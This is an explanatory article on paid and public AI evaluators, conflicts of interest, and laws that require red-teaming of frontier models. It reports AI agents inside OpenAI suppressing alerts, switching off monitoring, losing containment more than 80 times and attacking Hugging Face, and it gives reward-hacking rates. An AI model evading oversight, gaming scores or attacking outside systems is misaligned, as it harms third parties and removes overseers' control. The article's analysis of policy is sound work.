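A narrow assessment can still be a good one. METR chooses its own priorities within the training run it has access to, and can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. To find out whether that run taught a model to cheat, METR probably needs the run's records more than the company's messages. But it would need the messages to find out whether managers knew about the cheating and released the model anyway.

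### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access or both. In September more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, what appears to be the same letter says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

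Accenture would not meet that condition. Anthropic pays for the evaluation work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint group that helps other firms adopt Anthropic's products. A critical report could therefore endanger income elsewhere in Accenture. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, as reported by Infobae, include financial and operational independence from the company under review. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. He is right, but Accenture's reports would be easier to trust if it gave up either the evaluations or the joint group.

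Goodfire has a milder version of the problem, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping to fix models during training is valuable, but closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR doesn't take money from AI companies for its assessments, but it has acknowledged that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power.

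METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is good evidence that an evaluator in this position can still publish serious criticism. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But this is one case, and outsiders never see the criticisms an evaluator decided to soften.

Publicly funded testers don't depend on developers for money, and the government institutes that tested ChatGPT agent found serious flaws. However, a government can change what its testers look for, as Britain did with bias, or leave a report unpublished. Official testers also need the developer's permission unless they have a legal right of access, and the British institute didn't get permission for Claude Mythos 5.1.

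A pooled fund would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators. An evaluator that earns $5 million a year from one developer could lose all of it by publishing a harsh report. Suppose instead that five developers each pay $10 million a year into a fund, and an independent board divides the $50 million equally among ten evaluators. If one developer withdrew over a harsh report, each evaluator's share would fall from $5 million to $4 million. The board could also assign evaluators to companies, so that no developer could pick the most lenient one. A voluntary fund might still collapse if several companies left, and it wouldn't give evaluators access to developers' systems.

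Evaluators can also fund their own tests and use only models available to the public. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks for comparing models on risks such as hidden instructions in web pages and help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan funds the public tests, controls what it publishes and lets anyone reuse the results with credit. It has also published a conflict-of-interest policy.

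The company needs one because it also does private evaluations for AI developers. It built 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, which sells chips to much of the industry. In the first results for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended task), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Nothing suggests that the company favoured anyone, and other researchers can examine the published results.

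Public trackers can compare finished products and repeat the comparison after every update, which would show whether a repair to a released model lasted. But they can't examine a model that a developer uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI.

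## Legal duties to test, fix and report

The evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there by invitation. Several governments have tried to make testing a legal duty. Their laws differ on who must test, which harms count, whether outsiders take part, what the authorities get to see, and whether anyone must fix the model after a bad result.

### The American order of 2023

The first American attempt to regulate red-teaming required companies to report on their tests but did not clearly require them to run any. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models give the government their red-teaming results. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them, and President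 Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

### Europe's duty to attack your own model

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to test the general-purpose models they provide if those models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex on technical documentation gives red-teaming as an example of such testing. Companies must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and protect the models against theft.

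Article 55 doesn't specify which attacks to try, how many, or who should make them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides some of these details. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance another way.

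Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The breadth of these requirements explains why OpenAI has a second list of serious risks.

Signatories must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as running their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as another model whose risks they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty.

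The Code is vague about how much access these evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't specify what any of these involves. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a big jump in abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the results. This scale is sensible, but it is their own interpretation of the Code, so a company could offer much less and still claim to comply.

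After testing a model, a signatory to the Code may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or keep it off the market. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds, but it must send the AI Office a report on the model, so officials can at least see the criteria and question them. Companies must also make a first report of any serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

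These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. The law doesn't require outside involvement or any particular test, but it forbids materially false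 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This leaves out most of the harms that led to lawsuits in 2025. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over two years, they would count as 60 separate incidents, each below the threshold.

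The rules on reporting incidents are narrow too. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a loss of control, but only if it caused death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported any injuries from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, so that part of the law probably didn't apply. (Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, which might have applied to some of what the agents did.)

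New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. The act sets a stricter deadline than SB 53, requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has SB 315, which the sponsors of a federal bill describe as closely related to the other two.

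Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned outside checks on AI. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could then have used a model's certificate as a defence if they were sued over an injury. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct, but it didn't require developers to hire an auditor.

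### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. It has had some effect, since OpenAI's four agreements with evaluators are partly meant to honour it. But a company that breaks it has to explain itself only to the public and the White House, which has encouraged the industry to police itself.

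The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would replace AI developers' promises with legal duties in three tiers. All developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and have revenue above $50 million would also need a risk framework and a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

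This distinction between audit and verification matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give auditors and verifiers access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial stake in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. Verifiers would have to send their findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't edit them first.

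Verifiers could recommend repairs but not order them. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. An order could also cover a model that the developer uses only internally. The bill would count any loss of control as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

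The bill isn't law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. The main dispute is over state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. Trahan began to rewrite the bill after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would leave more protective state laws in place, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text.

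Technology companies want a single national rule so they don't have to follow a different one in each state. CCIA, their trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in the use of AI. The new version of the bill may lack a Republican sponsor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, so Trahan will probably have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the timing uncertain under divided government.

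### The duties compared

| Regime | Who, and for which harms | Must outsiders take part? | What do they report, and to whom? | Does a bad result oblige a repair? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26 operations; weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No | Red-team results, to the federal government | No | None in the order itself |
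| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of models with systemic risk; four named risks and any others they identify | Not under the Act; usually under the Code | Model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Yes, and the Commission can order measures | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers; catastrophic risks | No | Framework and test summaries, to the public; incidents, to the state within 15 days | Only as far as the company's own framework requires | $1 million per violation |
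| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers; catastrophic risks | No | Much the same as SB 53, but incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Companies whose heads signed; safety in general | Yes, as a promise | No legal duty | No legal duty | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Three tiers of developer; catastrophic risks | Yes, in the top two tiers | Audits, to the public with redactions; incidents, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Not automatically, but the Secretary could suspend the model | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

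Bias, emotional reliance and sexual images of real people don't appear in any of the American rows, unless someone reads the accord's "safety" broadly. American developers answer for these harms mostly under older, more general laws, and officials are now trying to apply such laws to red-teaming.

### Test records as evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the agency sent both companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas demand records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy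 policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

The FTC asked for both test records and marketing, so it can compare what a company knew with what it told customers. An advertisement that calls a product safe is much easier to challenge if an engineer had already reported that it was unsafe. The inquiry has not led to any public finding that either company broke the law. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the test ends in a real hack.

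California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community.

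Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. Bonta's complaint says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites two of the company's publications, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. In the other, it reported that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

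OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works, and these would cost far more.

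Other cases rely on internal warnings too. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman, and accuses the company of suppressing its own staff's concerns (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the violent activity of a user who later carried out a school shooting (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

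Records can also help a company. A log showing that testers found a flaw on Monday, engineers patched it on Tuesday and the testers confirmed the repair on Friday is good evidence of care. The log is much less helpful if it shows that a manager accepted the risk to meet a launch date instead of having the flaw fixed.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

This gives companies a reason to avoid recording problems, or even looking for them. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), for example, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages (awarded on top of compensation to punish a wrongdoer) over a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. Ford's own crash tests helped show that it had known of the danger. Without those tests, the victims would have found it harder to prove that Ford had consciously disregarded their safety.

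An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and the flaw, if present, has a 10% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit. The company would pay $50 million if it hadn't known about the flaw, but $500 million if a test report shows that it had. A test would certainly find the flaw, but a repair would cut the chance of a successful lawsuit only to 2%, because repairs to models are rarely complete.

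| What the company does | Chance of harm that leads to a lawsuit | Damages | Expected legal cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't test | 2% | $50 million | $1 million |
| Tests and repairs | 0.4% | $500 million | $2 million |
| Tests and does nothing | 2% | $500 million | $10 million |

Testing and repairing makes harm a fifth as likely, but it doubles the expected legal cost. The law rightly punishes a company that finds a flaw and ignores it, but it also punishes one that does its best to fix the flaw.

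Real companies have other reasons to test. Customers dislike faulty products, and engineers want to know what they have built. Ignorance isn't a reliable defence, because a court can ask what a careful company would have discovered. If every competitor tests for suicide risk in long conversations, a company that doesn't is likely to look negligent. The incentive not to test is strongest for the new harms that red-teaming is supposed to find, because no common practice exists for them yet.

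OpenAI's position in the California case differs slightly from the one in the table, because Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran the tests as well as to what it knew. Still, other companies will have noticed that OpenAI supplied the count of 80 incidents that became part of the case against it, and a company with worse records would have had a smaller number to report.

### Three ways to change the incentive

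The simplest answer is to make testing compulsory, as Europe has. In the example, an expected fine of $3 million would raise the cost of not testing to $4 million, making it cheaper to test and repair. But the company would then have a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to find anything. It could hire generalists, give them two days and restrict them to last year's attacks. The rule would raise prices or slow releases, and the public might get little more than paperwork in return unless an official with some technical skill reads the test plans.

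Another answer is legal privilege, which would keep test records out of court. Companies can already get limited protection by having their lawyers commission the work. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had arranged it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. A new law could protect red-teaming records more firmly. Damages would then fall to $50 million in every row of the table, and testing and repairing would cost only $200,000.

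However, testing and doing nothing would then cost $1 million, the same as not testing. Privilege encourages a company to test but removes the extra penalty for ignoring the results. Injured people would lose what may be their only proof, since they can't test a model that the developer has replaced. Regulators could keep their own access, but the protection would then depend on officials not using the records to sue, which is hard to count on after California's complaint.

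The third answer is to protect only companies that make prompt repairs. In the example, a company that tested and repaired would pay at most $50 million. Its expected cost would be $200,000, compared with $10 million for a company that did nothing. American evidence law already offers similar protection after an accident by generally barring plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove fault. But that rule doesn't exclude earlier test reports, so it gives little help to a company that finds a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

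For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy that lets it waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. A similar rule for AI would need to define "corrected". A filter that blocks only one wording of an attack shouldn't count, nor should a fix that makes the model refuse half of all chemistry questions. The rule could require an outsider to retry the attack with new variations and compare the model's behavior before and after the fix.

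Protecting companies that repair flaws promptly creates the best incentives, but someone injured by a flaw that was only partly fixed would receive less than under present law. It would be fairer to limit only punitive damages and keep full compensation. Privilege is worse for the public because it hides the records of careless companies as well as careful ones. A company could also use SB 813's certificate to defend itself against an injured person's claim, even if the certifier had missed something obvious.

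Under a clever provision of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be safe enough, unless it can show that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which could make the serious ones hard to find among the trivial.

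### Can a statute define red-teaming?

Supporters of a legal duty can argue that companies easily change voluntary commitments. OpenAI deleted its persuasion category without anyone's permission, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's usual test. Being careful also takes time, which puts a company behind less careful competitors, and a common rule would reduce that disadvantage. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, the methods could stop working while lawmakers wait for them to mature.

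Critics can reply that red-teaming is too poorly defined for the law to require. Feffer and colleagues found no shared definition of it in 2024, and attack success rates still depend heavily on the number of attempts and the choice of judge. A company could satisfy a bare duty of "adversarial testing" by having ten contractors test a model for an afternoon, and a regulator that tried to fine it would struggle to show which rule it had broken. The FRONTIER Act's standard is even looser. A model is acceptable under it if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree about that balance by a factor of a hundred.

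A precise definition also carries risks. If a statute named a benchmark, developers would train for it, and within a year or two the best models would all pass. For this reason, Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the law should license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. But competition could lead developers to pick the most lenient verifier, as companies have shopped around for credit ratings. The threat of losing a licence discourages verifiers from being lenient, but it takes effect only after a model has failed.

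A legislature can't define a good attack, as critics rightly say, but it can require a company to write down its threat model before the test, give outsiders a minimum number of days with the version it plans to release, keep every transcript, name the person who decides on each serious finding, and let the original testers retry the attack after a repair. An inspector without much technical training can check whether a company did these things. SecureBio got four days with Astra instead of the agreed five, which under such a law would be a violation punishable by a fine.
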